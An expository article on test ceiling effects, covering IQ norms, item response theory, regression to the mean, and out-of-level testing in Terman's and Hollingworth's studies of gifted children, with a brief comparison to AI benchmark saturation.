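# Out-of-level testing and ceiling effects: measuring exceptional ability in people and in AI systems

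## What a test ceiling is and why scores near it say little

A test has a ceiling when its hardest questions are too easy to distinguish between the best test-takers. Suppose two twelve-year-olds answer all 20 questions on an arithmetic test correctly. One has only just mastered the school syllabus, while the other has spent a year working through university algebra. No one could tell them apart from their scores alone. Psychologists call this loss of information a ceiling effect, and it occurs when many test-takers score at or near the maximum. Rosen, in *What is Above-Grade-Level Testing?*, compares it to ten adults in a room four feet high. All of them have to crouch, so an observer learns only that each is taller than four feet.

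The problem is most serious in the study of exceptional ability, because a test for all children of a given age contains few questions that the most able find hard. It also occurs in the evaluation of AI systems, where it is usually called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation by how far the top models on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) have become statistically indistinguishable. The mathematics is the same in both fields, and psychologists worked out most of it while studying people.

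### Norms and the two kinds of IQ

A raw score, the number of questions someone answered correctly, means little without other people's scores to compare it with. Norms are tables that convert a raw score into a standing relative to a reference group, called the norm sample. According to a National Academies glossary, norms are usually meant to represent a larger population, such as all the test-takers in a country. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 68% of people fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

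The original IQ was a ratio, not a score based on standard deviations. It was mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A child's mental age is the age at which the average child does equally well on the test, so an eight-year-old who performs like an average twelve-year-old has a ratio IQ of 150. This works tolerably for children but badly for adults because, as the textbook chapter *Intelligent Thinking* explains, mental growth levels off while age keeps increasing. For a while, testers dealt with this by treating every adult as 16 years old, a fix that the test publisher RIOT IQ (2025) calls "never very satisfactory".

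A ratio IQ also has a ceiling that falls as a child gets older. If the hardest questions on a test correspond to a mental age of 18, the highest possible score is 300 for a six-year-old, 150 for a twelve-year-old and 120 for a fifteen-year-old. The 1916 Stanford-Binet, which the psychologist Lewis Terman used in his study of gifted children, had this kind of ceiling.

Modern tests report a deviation IQ, which is a person's distance from the average of their own age group, scaled to a mean of 100 and usually a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above average, and 160 is four. This makes scores comparable across ages, but very few people score that high. Under a normal curve, about 1 person in 44 scores above 130, 1 in 740 above 145 and 1 in 31,600 above 160. A norm sample of 2,000 people would on average include fewer than three above 145, and most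 likely nobody above 160. The highest scores in the norm table are therefore based on very few people, or on an assumption about the shape of the curve, even when the test's questions are hard enough.

### How much an answer reveals

To see why scores near the maximum carry so little information, it helps to have a model of what happens when a person meets a question. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that place test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Livingston, in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, presents it as a theory of probability: how likely is this person to answer this question correctly? The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model:

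P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here P is the chance of a correct answer. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Someone one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance, someone two units above has 88%, and someone five units above has 99.3%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The model is also called the one-parameter model because questions differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter version adds how sharply a question separates people of different ability, and the three-parameter version also adds how easily they can guess the answer.

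On a test of n equally difficult questions, a person's expected score is n·P, and the information the test provides about that person is n·P·(1−P). P·(1−P) is largest when P is one half and approaches zero as P nears 0 or 1. An examiner who already knows that a child will get a question right learns nothing by asking it. The standard error, the expected size of the chance error in an estimated ability, is one divided by the square root of the information. Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* explains it with a thought experiment in which one person takes the same test many times with no memory of the earlier sittings. The standard error is how much the resulting estimates would scatter around that person's real ability.

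In this example, the two twelve-year-olds have abilities of 3 and 5, and each takes two 20-question tests. Every question on the easy test has difficulty 0, and every question on the hard test has difficulty 4.

| Test | Ability | Chance per question | Expected score | Chance of a perfect score | Information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty 0) | 3 | 95.3% | 19.1 | 38% | 0.90 | 1.05 |
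| Easy (difficulty 0) | 5 | 99.3% | 19.9 | 87% | 0.13 | 2.7 |
| Hard (difficulty 4) | 3 | 26.9% | 5.4 | practically zero | 3.93 | 0.50 |
| Hard (difficulty 4) | 5 | 73.1% | 14.6 | 0.2% | 3.93 | 0.50 |

The two children are two units apart, a large difference that makes the stronger child's odds of success on any given question more than seven times the weaker child's. On the easy test, their expected scores differ by only 0.8 of a question, so one careless mistake can reverse their order. The standard error for the stronger child is 2.7 units, larger than the two-unit gap between them. On the hard test, they differ by about nine questions, and the standard error is a quarter of the two-unit gap.

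An examiner may have to decide whether a child's ability is 3 or 5. A score of 20 out of 20 on the easy test favours 5 by 2.3 to 1, because a child at 5 has an 87% chance of that score and a child at 3 has a 38% chance. A score of 15 on the hard test favours 5 by about 22,000 to 1, although both tests have 20 questions and take a similar amount of time.

Raw scores alone can give the opposite impression. On the easy test, the stronger child would score 19 or 20 in 99 sittings out of 100. The score is this steady because it barely rises with ability at this level, so a child at 6 or at 8 would also score 19 or 20 almost every time.

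Real tests mix easy and hard questions, and a test's information is the sum of what each question contributes. Most of that information tends to be at the ability levels where most test-takers are. Briggs, in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, fitted a two-parameter model to 1,500 students' answers to 31 mathematics questions from a Colorado state test. On 23 of the questions, a student of average ability had a better than even chance of answering correctly, and the test was most informative slightly below average ability. That design is sensible for a state achievement test, which has to serve ordinary students, but it provides little information about the best ones.

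### Why a perfect score has no best estimate

The usual way to estimate ability is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. On the easy test, this estimate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Ten right out of 20 gives an ability of 0, and 11 right gives 0.20. The steps are larger near the top, where 18 right gives 2.20 and 19 right gives 2.94. With 20 right, the number of wrong answers is zero, so the formula gives no finite estimate.

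The probability of a perfect score is P raised to the 20th power. It is 38% for a person at ability 3, 70% at 4, 87% at 5, 95% at 6 and 99.9% at 10, and it keeps rising towards 100% without reaching it. For a child with a perfect score, a higher ability estimate therefore always fits the answers slightly better, so no best-fitting value exists. The two- and three-parameter models have the same problem. According to Baker's textbook, scoring programs have to guard against it by dropping the test-taker from the analysis and printing a row of asterisks instead of an estimate. Two students in the Colorado data had perfect scores, and the software Briggs used returned infinity for both.

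An examiner can get a finite estimate by assuming how ability is distributed in the population (a prior). If the examiner assumes a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable ability for someone who scores 20 out of 20 on the easy test is about 2.1. With a standard deviation of 2, it rises to 3.2. The child's answers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption. Under either assumption, a child with an ability of 3 and a child with an ability of 5 get the same estimate if both answer every question correctly.

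*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) reanalysed answers to five questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, using a scale from 0% (complete ignorance) to 100% (mastery). Test-takers who answered all five correctly were estimated at 67%, 75% or 100%, depending on the estimation method.

No statistical model can separate people who answer every question correctly, because their data are the same. Choi gives this explanation for the results of a simulation in which he compared a standard item response model with his own model, which he had designed with a bounded scale. He generated answers to a fixed test and raised the average ability of the simulated population step by step until about a quarter of it scored perfectly. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from about 0.54 to about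 0.28 (a value of 1 would mean a perfect ordering), and the number of different estimates fell from nearly 370 to about 43. The two models did almost equally badly, and Choi reports that he found no advantage for his own, though he had been looking for one.

### Regression to the mean

High scores also tend to overstate ability, even on a test with no ceiling, because every score contains some chance error and the people with the highest scores tend to be those whose errors went in their favour. Someone who scores an IQ of 160 could have a true level of 150 and have had a good day, or a true level of 170 and have had a bad one. The first is more likely because there are far more people at 150 than at 170.

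The size of the correction depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A formula from the American psychologist Truman Kelley, which Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, examines in detail, gives the expected true score as:

expected true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

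At a reliability of 0.90, which is good for a psychological test, an observed IQ of 160 gives an estimated true score of 0.90 × 160 + 0.10 × 100 = 154. The correction grows with distance from the average, from 1.5 points at a score of 115 to 3 points at 130 and 6 points at 160. The standard error of the estimate is 4.5 points, so the true score of a person who scored 160 probably lies between 145 and 163.

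This matters for any study that selects people for high scores and then follows them. If researchers select children on one test and give them another, the group's average will drop even if no child has changed. PsyPost's *Most children identified as gifted at age 7* describes research in which most children who scored high at seven did not keep that standing into adolescence. The researchers take this as evidence that children are intellectually mobile. Some of the movement is surely real, but chance error in the first score would have produced part of the drop.

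Brennan has reservations about applying the formula to individuals. It assumes a straight-line relation between observed and true scores, which nobody can check directly. Its estimates for individuals are also biased, and are too low on average for people who really are far above the mean. The result depends on which group's mean and reliability the tester uses, so in principle a child has a separate corrected score for each group the child belongs to. If the child with 160 attends a school where the average IQ is 120, and the reliability there is also 0.90, the expected true score becomes 156.

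A ceiling makes high scores harder to interpret in two ways. First, a test's published reliability is an average that mostly describes people in the middle of the range. Near the top, the standard error grows and the effective reliability is lower. At a reliability of 0.70, an observed 160 would shrink to an estimated 142. Second, a person with the maximum score may be far above it, as the stronger of the two twelve-year-olds is, in which case the score is already too low. The score alone doesn't show whether luck raised it more than the ceiling lowered it for a given person.

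### Four remedies

Testers have tried four ways to measure ability above a test's ceiling: a test made for a more advanced group, a longer score table for the same test, a new and harder test, and a set of linked tests. Each depends on an assumption that can be false.

Out-of-level, or above-level, testing means giving children a test made for an older group. The Belin-Blank Center's *Academic Talent Search* at the University of Iowa works this way, and American talent searches have given twelve-year-olds the SAT, a university admission test, since the 1970s. In the worked example, this means moving the children from questions of difficulty 0 to questions of difficulty 4, which reduces the standard error for the stronger child from 2.7 to 0.5. The approach is attractive because the harder test already exists, along with norms for the older group. LeBeau, Assouline and colleagues (2020) applied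 item response theory to the above-level scores of 1,893 high-achieving pupils in grades four to six, to widen the range of ability estimates further. For the approach to work, the test must measure roughly the same thing in a child as in a seventeen-year-old. A hard question about material that most twelve-year-olds have never met may mainly identify the few whose parents or schools taught it early.

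Extending the norms is easier than retesting. Publishers often give every raw score above some point the same top standard score. If a table gives 18, 19 and 20 correct the same IQ, an extended table can give each its own. But everyone with 20 out of 20 still ties, and the standard error near the top is as large as before. The publisher also has to find enough high scorers to calculate the new values, and by the figures above an ordinary norm sample has almost none.

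A new, harder test supplies more difficult questions, but its author has to find out how difficult they are. A person of ability 0 gets a question of difficulty 4 right about 2% of the time (and on a multiple-choice test most of those successes would be guesses). To calibrate such a question, the author needs a good number of people who can solve it. They are rare, so the author usually has to advertise for them, and the volunteers are unlikely to resemble a random sample of the very able. The norms at the top of the new test then describe the volunteers rather than very able people in general. The new questions may also be hard because they need obscure knowledge or a great deal of patience, rather than more reasoning.

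Linking places different tests on one scale through shared test-takers or questions. Suppose nobody knows how much harder the second test in the example is than the first. A group of people at ability 2 takes both and averages 17.6 on the easy test and 2.4 on the hard one. Their odds of success are about 55 times lower on the hard test. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, so the hard test sits 4 units above the easy one. A person who takes only the hard test can then receive a score on the common scale. Without shared test-takers or questions, scores from separate calibrations are not comparable. In another simulation, Choi kept the abilities of 200 people fixed and recalibrated the same test in increasingly able populations. The estimates of those 200 people's abilities shifted by about 70% of the spread in scores.

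According to Baker's textbook, an easy test and a hard one give the same estimate of ability, apart from chance error, if two conditions hold. The difficulties of the questions must be on a common scale, and all the questions must measure the same underlying trait. Linking can achieve only the first. If the easy test is mostly arithmetic and the hard one relies heavily on vocabulary, the shift of 4 units mixes a difference in difficulty with a difference in subject, and the group's two averages would look the same as if only difficulty differed.

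## Terman's gifted study and the tests that were too easy for its subjects

In 1921 Lewis Terman of Stanford University set out to find a thousand or more of the brightest schoolchildren in California and follow them into adult life. Terman doubted the belief, held by many doctors and teachers of the time, that precocious children grew up sickly, unstable or dull. His study, which he and his colleagues published in a series of volumes called *Genetic Studies of Genius*, did much to discredit it. The study also had a ceiling problem twice. The test Terman used to select the children was too easy for the older ones, and almost twenty years later he had to build a new test to measure the group as adults.

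### How Terman found the children

Terman could not afford to test every child in the state, so he relied on teachers to pick candidates. *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (Terman and Oden, 1947) describes how each teacher in grades three to eight named the three brightest children in the class, the youngest child, and the brightest child from the previous year. These children took a written group test. Those who scored well took a shortened version of the Stanford-Binet, an individual intelligence test that Terman had published in 1916, and those who did well on that took the full version. Terman set the cutoff at an IQ of 140 to keep the group well within the top 1%. He also admitted about 60 children who scored between 135 and 139, mostly siblings of other members or older children whose IQs he thought the test had underestimated.

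The most productive question on the teachers' form asked them to name the youngest child in the class. Children named as youngest qualified slightly more often than those named as brightest. Terman and Oden explain that teachers tended to judge children by how much they knew and made little allowance for age, even when a nine-year-old knew as much as eleven-year-old classmates.

This search covered about 160,000 pupils and found 661 who qualified. Volunteers and earlier studies supplied another 365 children with high Stanford-Binet scores. A further 444 entered through group tests, nearly all of them junior and senior high school pupils who took the written Terman Group Test. In 1927–28 Terman added 58 siblings, bringing the total to 1,528 (857 male and 671 female).

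### The ceiling of the 1916 Stanford-Binet

The Stanford-Binet grouped short tasks by age, and each task a child passed added a few months to the child's mental age. A child who passed everything up to the 14-year level had a mental age of 14. Only two levels came after that, "average adult" and "superior adult", with six tasks each. The average-adult tasks were worth five months each and the superior-adult tasks six. A child who passed every task therefore had a mental age of 14 years plus 30 months plus 36 months, or 19 years 6 months.

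Because this was a ratio IQ, the highest possible score fell as a child got older. The table shows this maximum, the score Terman required for entry, and the maximum after his later correction.

| Age | Highest possible IQ | IQ required for entry | Highest IQ after Terman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 244 | 140 | 269 |
| 10 | 195 | 140 | 215 |
| 11 | 177 | 139 | 195 |
| 12 | 163 | 137 | 179 |
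| 13 | 150 | 134 | 165 |
| 14 | 139 | Stanford-Binet not used | 154 |
| Adult (counted as 16) | 122 | Stanford-Binet not used | 134 |

A child aged 13 years 11 months who passed every task on the scale would just have reached an IQ of 140, and a month later the same performance would have scored below 140. The oldest age at which a child could score 170 was about 11 years 6 months.

High scores below the maximum also depended on a convention. According to *The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale*, Terman's group standardised the tasks at the two adult levels chiefly on 400 adults. The scale treated mental growth as complete at about 16, so there is no age at which the average person has a mental age of 19. Terman chose credits of five and six months per task so that ordinary adults would score at the average-adult level, and he admitted that these values were in a sense arbitrary.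 A ten-year-old with an IQ above 160 had a mental age above 16, so the top part of that child's score depended on them. If Terman had made the superior-adult tasks worth four months each, the maximum IQ at age ten would have been 185 instead of 195.

### Terman's corrections

Terman knew that the scale was too short for the older children in his study, so he lowered the entry score in steps, from 140 for children under 11 to 132 for those approaching 14. He also raised the mental age of every child who had passed at least five of the twelve adult tasks. Five passes earned three extra months, and each further pass earned three more, up to 24 months for a child who passed all twelve. For example, a child of exactly 13 who passed nine of them had a mental age of 18 and an IQ of 138. The correction added 15 months, which raised the IQ to 148.

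The extra months are an extrapolation. On most of the scale, a child passed every task at some level, then fewer at each later level until they passed none. Terman's assistants found that the number of passes fell at a fairly constant rate. When a child was still passing tasks at the last level, the assistants used that rate to estimate how many more months the child would have earned on a longer scale. This assumes that harder tasks would have behaved like the existing ones, and that a very able twelve-year-old's performance tapers off in the same way as a younger child's. The correction also gave everyone with the same number of passes the same bonus, so two children who passed all twelve adult tasks at the same age still tied.

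After the correction, the average IQ at every age was between about 149 and 154. Terman took this as a sign that the correction worked, but it is weak evidence because he had selected all the children for scoring above roughly the same cutoff. Even so, about 8% of the ten- and eleven-year-olds in the main group had corrected IQs of 170 or more, compared with 2% of the twelve- and thirteen-year-olds. Terman thought most of this drop occurred because the brightest older children had already left for high school. But Terman and Oden acknowledge that the correction was too small in many cases.

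The high school pupils' scores show the same compression. They averaged 142.6 on the Terman Group Test, with a standard deviation of 4.8, while the children who took the Stanford-Binet averaged 151, with a standard deviation of 10.6. None of the high school pupils scored 170 or above. Terman and Oden estimate that the test's low ceiling lowered their average by at least 8 to 10 points. They regard these pupils as at least as able as the rest, partly because the pupils did slightly better on an adult test in 1940. But they also note that tests predict adult ability better when children are older, so some of the pupils' advantage in 1940 may come from their age when first tested.

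### Comparing the sample with the normal curve

If Terman had found every eligible child, the scores in his sample would look like the top end of the distribution for all children. Keating (1975), in *Possible Sampling Bias in Genetic Studies of Genius*, checked this against a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 16, on which 0.62% of children score above 140. That is about 1,042 of the 168,000 pupils Terman originally reported for the main search, but he found 649. On the same curve, children above 140 would have a mean of about 145 and a standard deviation of 4.8, whereas those Terman found had a mean of 151 and a standard deviation of 10.2.

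Keating concluded that the search had probably missed between 24% and nearly 40% of the eligible children, compared with Terman's estimate of 10% to 20%. The 24% figure comes from a second calculation, using percentages Terman had published for the 1916 test. Keating suggested that most of the missing children had IQs in the 140s. Terman had expected the children he overlooked to be less advanced at school, and in some cases very shy or lazy.

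The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. With 15 instead of 16, the normal curve gives about 640 children above 140, almost exactly the number Terman found. With 13.5, which Keating inferred from the original data for the 1916 test, it gives only 267, far fewer than Terman found. Terman and Oden cite two large Scottish samples with standard deviations close to 16, which supports Keating's main calculation, but an error of one point would still remove the shortfall.

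The high average is more robust, because the expected value stays between 143 and 145 under all three assumptions. But missed borderline cases can't fully explain it. Of the 1,070 children who entered through the Stanford-Binet, 77 had IQs of 170 or more. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 16 predicts one or two such children in a school population of a quarter of a million, and missing children in the 140s would not increase the number above 170. More likely, ratio IQs did not follow the normal curve that far out, and Terman's added months would have raised some children's scores further.

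Terman's spot checks are better evidence on how many children he missed. His assistants returned to a San Francisco school where they had found 28 qualifying children, asked the teachers for new names, and found ten more. A repeat search at a Los Angeles school found none. In Santa Barbara, where a colleague gave the group test to whole classes, teachers had failed to nominate about a quarter of the children who qualified or probably would have. Terman and Oden, citing checks in which examiners tested every pupil in three schools, estimated that the search had found close to 90% of qualifying children. It seems plausible that Terman missed between 10% and 25%. Keating thinks the study's main conclusions hold despite his criticism. He advises caution where the gifted group differed only slightly from ordinary children, since the children Terman missed were probably more like ordinary children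 than the ones he found.

### The Concept Mastery Test

By 1940 the group's members were about 30 on average, and Terman wanted to know whether they had kept their lead. An adult could score no higher than 122 on the 1916 Stanford-Binet, and the 1937 revision was also too easy for many of them. The psychologist Edward Thorndike's CAVD test was hard enough but took three or four hours. Terman and his colleagues therefore wrote the Concept Mastery Test, which took about half an hour. He later prepared a second version, Form T, for a follow-up in the early 1950s.

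The 1940 version has two parts. In the first, the test-taker labels each of 120 word pairs, such as "peculation" and "embezzlement", as synonyms or antonyms. The second has 70 analogies, such as "Gascon is to France as Walloon is to which country?", each with three possible answers. Scorers deduct marks for wrong answers to offset guessing, and the maximum score is 190. To choose the questions, Terman's team gave a longer draft to 136 second-year students at Stanford, split the class in half by total score, and kept the questions that the top half answered correctly more often than the bottom half.

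This test had enough room at the top. The 954 members who took it scored from the teens to 172, with an average of 96 and a standard deviation of 30. Its reliability in the Stanford class implies a standard error of about 10 points, so most of the spread in the gifted group probably reflects real differences. The averages of several groups help to interpret the scores:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
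| Wilson College first-year students | 55 |
| Stanford second-year students | 58 |
| Husbands and wives of the gifted group | 61 |
| Gifted group | 96 |
| Members of the gifted group elected to the honour society Phi Beta Kappa | 114 |

The analogies had a lower ceiling than the word pairs, and a few people answered nearly all of them correctly.

Terman made the Concept Mastery test hard enough for the gifted group, which made it too hard for most other people. It could not distinguish between adults in the lower half of the population, so he could not calculate norms directly. Terman and Oden instead linked it to the Stanford-Binet through 81 Wilson College students who had taken both tests. The standard deviation in that class was 9.6 IQ points on the Stanford-Binet and 22 points on the Concept Mastery test. If the same ratio holds for everyone, the standard deviation of Concept Mastery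 scores among all adults is about 37. The average adult's score was estimated indirectly at 2. The gifted group's score of 96 would then be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 140.

The statistician Quinn McNemar, who wrote a chapter of the same book, pooled data from several groups and got a standard deviation of 45, which lowers the estimate to 134. The choice of linking group therefore changes the result by 6 IQ points.

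On either estimate, the group's average had dropped from about 151. McNemar calculated that chance error would have lowered scores on a retest by 4 or 5 points even within a month of the first test, and the difference in content between the two tests would lower them further. Terman and Oden estimated the real decline at 5 to 10 points. They attributed it to changes in the rate of mental growth after childhood, and to schooling and environment.

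The Concept Mastery Test also favours people who read widely. Terman and Oden tried to draw the questions from many fields, including science, music and sport, but most of the sample questions they print depend on knowing words or facts. One of the few exceptions is an analogy based on cube roots (8 is to 2 as 1,000 is to 10). Terman and Oden accept that schooling probably affects scores on their test more than scores on the Stanford-Binet. Members who had done best on school achievement tests in 1922 averaged 116 on the Concept Mastery Test in 1940, and those who had done worst averaged 70. The test predicted grades in the Stanford class about as well as a three-hour entrance examination did (correlations of 0.49 and 0.50), so it is an efficient measure of academic aptitude.

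About 7% of the gifted group scored below 50, which is roughly the average for American college students. Some of them had graduated with honours or had very successful careers in law, medicine or engineering. Terman and Oden suspect that some of these people hadn't tried hard. The content of the test may also have lowered scores, at least for the engineers.

### Members who scored above 170 as children

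About 80 members, 47 of them men, had childhood IQs of 170 or more. Their average was about 25 points above that of the group as a whole. If IQ differences this far up the scale matter, these people should have done noticeably better as adults. Terman and Oden compared them with the whole group, which includes them, using data from 1940:

| | Men, 170+ | All men | Women, 170+ | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
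| Graduated from college | 85% | 70% | 63% | 66% |
| Average grade of A in college | 30% | 12% | 21% | 12% |
| Average grade below B in college | 28% | 27% | 14% | 21% |
| In a profession | 62% | 45% | – | – |
| Concept Mastery score | 118 | 98 | 115 | 94 |

The men above 170 were more likely than the men overall to finish college, get top grades and enter a profession. Their average income was almost the same, but they were about two and a half years younger. The women above 170 differed little from the women overall in education or occupation, at a time when few careers were open to most women. Health, marriage rates and divorce rates were also similar. Terman and Oden conclude that the highest scorers achieved more on average, but that no IQ line separates potential genius from the rest. Some of the most successful members had scores no higher than the group's average.

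This is weaker evidence against the importance of very high ability than it seems, because the people who scored above 170 as children were less exceptional as adults than those scores suggest. On the Concept Mastery Test, they were only 20 or 21 points ahead of the whole group, or about 7 to 9 IQ points on the two linking estimates above, so a childhood gap of 25 IQ points had shrunk by more than half. Some of the shrinkage is regression to the mean, and some may be real change or the difference in content between the tests.

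The ceiling also made the comparison less clear. A child older than 11 years 6 months could reach 170 only through Terman's correction, and no one who took the Terman Group Test reached it. As Terman and Oden point out, the whole group therefore contains an unknown number of people who belonged with the highest scorers.

The outcomes they measured also have a ceiling. Because 70% of the men graduated from college, graduation doesn't distinguish well between them. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue that a study of differences within the top 1% needs tests with a high enough ceiling, large samples, a long follow-up, and several kinds of outcome that are either rare or have high ceilings. Terman's follow-up was long enough, but 80 people are too few for studying rare achievements, and degrees and job categories are too common to be good substitutes.

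### Shockley and Alvarez

Terman's search is often criticised for rejecting two boys who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. William Shockley shared the 1956 prize for the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won the 1968 prize for his work in particle physics. Both had scored too low in Terman's screening, and none of the people he selected won a Nobel Prize.

The ceiling of the Stanford-Binet does not explain this. Shockley was 11 or 12 during the main search and Alvarez was 10 or 11, and children of those ages could score above 155.

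Some psychologists who study mathematical and spatial talent blame the content of the test. The Stanford-Binet relied heavily on language. Two of its twelve adult tasks were vocabulary tests, and others involved interpreting fables or recalling a passage. Only a few, such as a paper-cutting problem, called for spatial or quantitative reasoning. To save time, Terman also let his examiners reject children aged seven or older from non-immigrant families on vocabulary alone. A child with extraordinary mathematical ability and an ordinary vocabulary could have failed at that point. Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, later searched for such children with a mathematics test designed for older students.

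However, Terman worried about selecting children who were only good with words, so for the group test he chose the less verbal of two versions, which included arithmetic. To show that the content of the tests kept Shockley and Alvarez out of the study, one would need results for each task showing that they scored low on the verbal tasks and high on the quantitative ones.

Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman*, argue that Terman's failure to select two future Nobel laureates needs no special explanation. They simulated his selection from 168,000 candidates, accounting for the reliability of the IQ scores and the relation between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. The simulated searches were unlikely to select future laureates, mostly because laureates are so rare and the IQ cutoff was so high. The changes that would have let Terman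 select one or both of the laureates he missed were impractical.

A rough calculation illustrates their point. Two of the 168,000 children became laureates, or 1 in 84,000. Even if each of the 649 children Terman selected in the main search had been 50 times as likely as the average candidate to win a Nobel Prize, the expected number of laureates among them would be only about 0.4, and the chance of having none would be about two in three. So a test could be a very good predictor by ordinary standards and still miss both boys.

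This is a good defence against the charge that the omission discredits the study or intelligence tests in general, but it doesn't show that Terman's test had the right content for finding physicists. The simulation takes the relation between IQ and Nobel Prizes as given, and a test with more quantitative and spatial reasoning might have correlated more closely with physics prizes. Warne and colleagues conclude that predicting eminence requires measures of several abilities and of other traits. Two cases are too few to tell how much a different test would have helped.

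## Hollingworth's children above 180 IQ

*Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet* (Hollingworth, 1942) describes twelve children who scored higher on the Stanford-Binet than most of Terman's top group. Leta Hollingworth taught educational psychology at Teachers College, Columbia University. In November 1916 she was teaching a course on mentally deficient children and wanted her students to see a bright child take the test, for contrast. Two teachers at a nearby school suggested a boy of 8 years 4 months, whom the book calls Child E. He took the test over two class periods in front of about thirty students and scored a mental age of 15 years 7 months, an IQ of 187.

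Hollingworth reported this as "at least" 187 and wrote that E had exhausted the scale. E's task record doesn't quite support that, because the scale still contained questions he couldn't answer. He lost some credit at the 14-year level, then passed three of the six average-adult tasks and two of the six superior-adult tasks. Terman's correction for children near the top would have added three months to E's mental age and raised his IQ to 190.

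### How she found and followed the children

Hollingworth looked for similar children for the next 23 years, mostly in her spare time. She searched systematically only in 1922–23 and 1935–36, when she was choosing pupils for special classes in two New York schools. The other children came to her attention in various ways. Child A's parents brought him to her when he was six because he didn't fit in at school. A headmaster wrote to her about Child C, who had a phenomenal verbal memory and would not play with other children. Child F did so well on a group test that the examiners suspected coaching. She found twelve in all after testing thousands of children.

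Hollingworth had written up the first five cases by the mid-1920s but held the manuscript back, and she died in 1939 before finishing it. Her husband Harry, also a psychologist, wrote the other seven accounts from her files and filled the last chapters with papers she had already published. The book records each child's family history, early development, schooling and test scores, though some accounts are much fuller than others. The Davidson Institute's *Extreme Precocity* identifies early talking and reading as the clearest differences between these children and average ones. Of the children whose age at learning to read is recorded in the book, half could read by three. The children learned to walk at the usual time.

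The amount of retesting also varied. Child A took the Stanford-Binet at least six times, while the book gives only one Stanford-Binet result each for Children E and I. Where there are several results, they don't always agree:

| Child | Stanford-Binet IQs, with age in years and months |
|---|---|
| F | 162 (9y 5m), 182 (10y 5m) |
| G | 163 (6y 7m), 192 (almost 8y) |
| H | 183 (3y), 148 (5y 11m), 189 (9y 1m) |
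| K | 143 (6y 4m), 178 (8y 3m) |

K never quite reached 180, and the other three each have a score well below it. Young children can have bad days, and Hollingworth predicted after K's first test that he would do much better under proper conditions. But counting a child's best score favours lucky results, and a child who has taken the test before has an advantage. Hollingworth made this objection herself about a Los Angeles girl who scored 175 at age five and 214 at eight, and she thought 175 was probably closer to the truth. By the same rule, F, G and K would not have qualified.

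### Giving adult tests to children

When Child G was nine, Hollingworth noted that the Stanford-Binet had begun to "run down" in his case. She wrote that next time she would need a test scored in points, which would place him among adults. She had been doing such out-of-level testing since the early 1920s, mainly with Army Alpha and Thorndike's CAVD. Army Alpha was a written test with a maximum of 212 points that the US Army had given to recruits in the First World War. Terman had considered the CAVD too slow for his own follow-up.

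Child A's scores show why she needed them:

| Age | Stanford-Binet mental age | Ratio IQ | Army Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6y 6m | 12y 2m | 187 | – |
| 7y 6m | 14y 4m | 191 | 76 |
| 7y 10m | 14y 8m | 187 | – |
| 8y 8m | – | – | 95 |
| 9y 6m | 16y 11m | 178 | 128 |
| 10y 6m | Passed 4 of the 6 hardest tasks | – | 166 |
| 11y 6m | Passed all 6 | 170 at most | 162 and 168 |
| 12y 5m | – | – | 175 |
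| 14y 7m | – | – | 194 |
| 17y 7m | – | – | 204 |

At eleven and a half, Child A passed every task at the top level of the Stanford-Binet. The highest IQ the test could give at his age was 170, about 20 points below his score at seven. His Army Alpha scores kept rising for another six years. Practice may explain some of the rise, since he took the test often, but by 14 he had outscored his father, a marine engineer who scored 180 on the same test.

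Child C is an even clearer case. At 9 years 10 months he had a mental age of 18 years 6 months, which gave him an IQ of 188. Exactly two years later he got the same mental age, which would give a ratio IQ of 156. Hollingworth recorded only that the scale no longer measured him. Meanwhile, his Army Alpha score rose from 146 points at age nine to 195 at twelve.

The adult tests also separated children whom the Stanford-Binet had placed close together. Children A, D and H all had IQs between 183 and 191 on their first tests. At about ten and a half, H scored 135 on Army Alpha, the median for second-year college students. A scored 166 and D scored 185. Scores on two versions of the test taken close together could differ by 6 or 7 points, as A's did at eleven, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 50-point gap between H and D.

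CAVD gave a similar result a few years later. The median among graduates at good professional schools was 415 points, a quarter of them scored above 421, and the best scores were around 440. A scored 422 at about 17. E scored 441 at 18, and C scored 435 at 13 and 446 at 18. So A was roughly at the upper quartile of this group, while C and E were level with its best members. Their childhood IQs of 187 to 191 had not predicted this difference. By then some of the children were also reaching the top of the adult tests. C scored 210 of the 212 points on Army Alpha at 19, and F "went through the ceiling" of CAVD at about the same age.

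Tests made for college students could also show where a child was not advanced. At 13, C took 14 short tests normed on 100 first-year students at Barnard College. He scored about two standard deviations above their average at building words from letters and at completing sentences, but half a standard deviation below it at checking numbers. At ten, two months after her Army Alpha, H took a college science test and scored at the 11th percentile. She had presumably learned little of the material. A low score on an out-of-level test may therefore reflect what a child has studied more than how well the child reasons.

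### What a ratio IQ of 180 means

If IQs follow a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 16, then 180 is five standard deviations above average, and about one child in 3.5 million should reach it. The twelve were born between 1908 and 1929, when roughly three million children were born in New York City, so the curve predicts about one child above 180 among them. Hollingworth found twelve (or eleven, without K) in a search she never claimed was complete.

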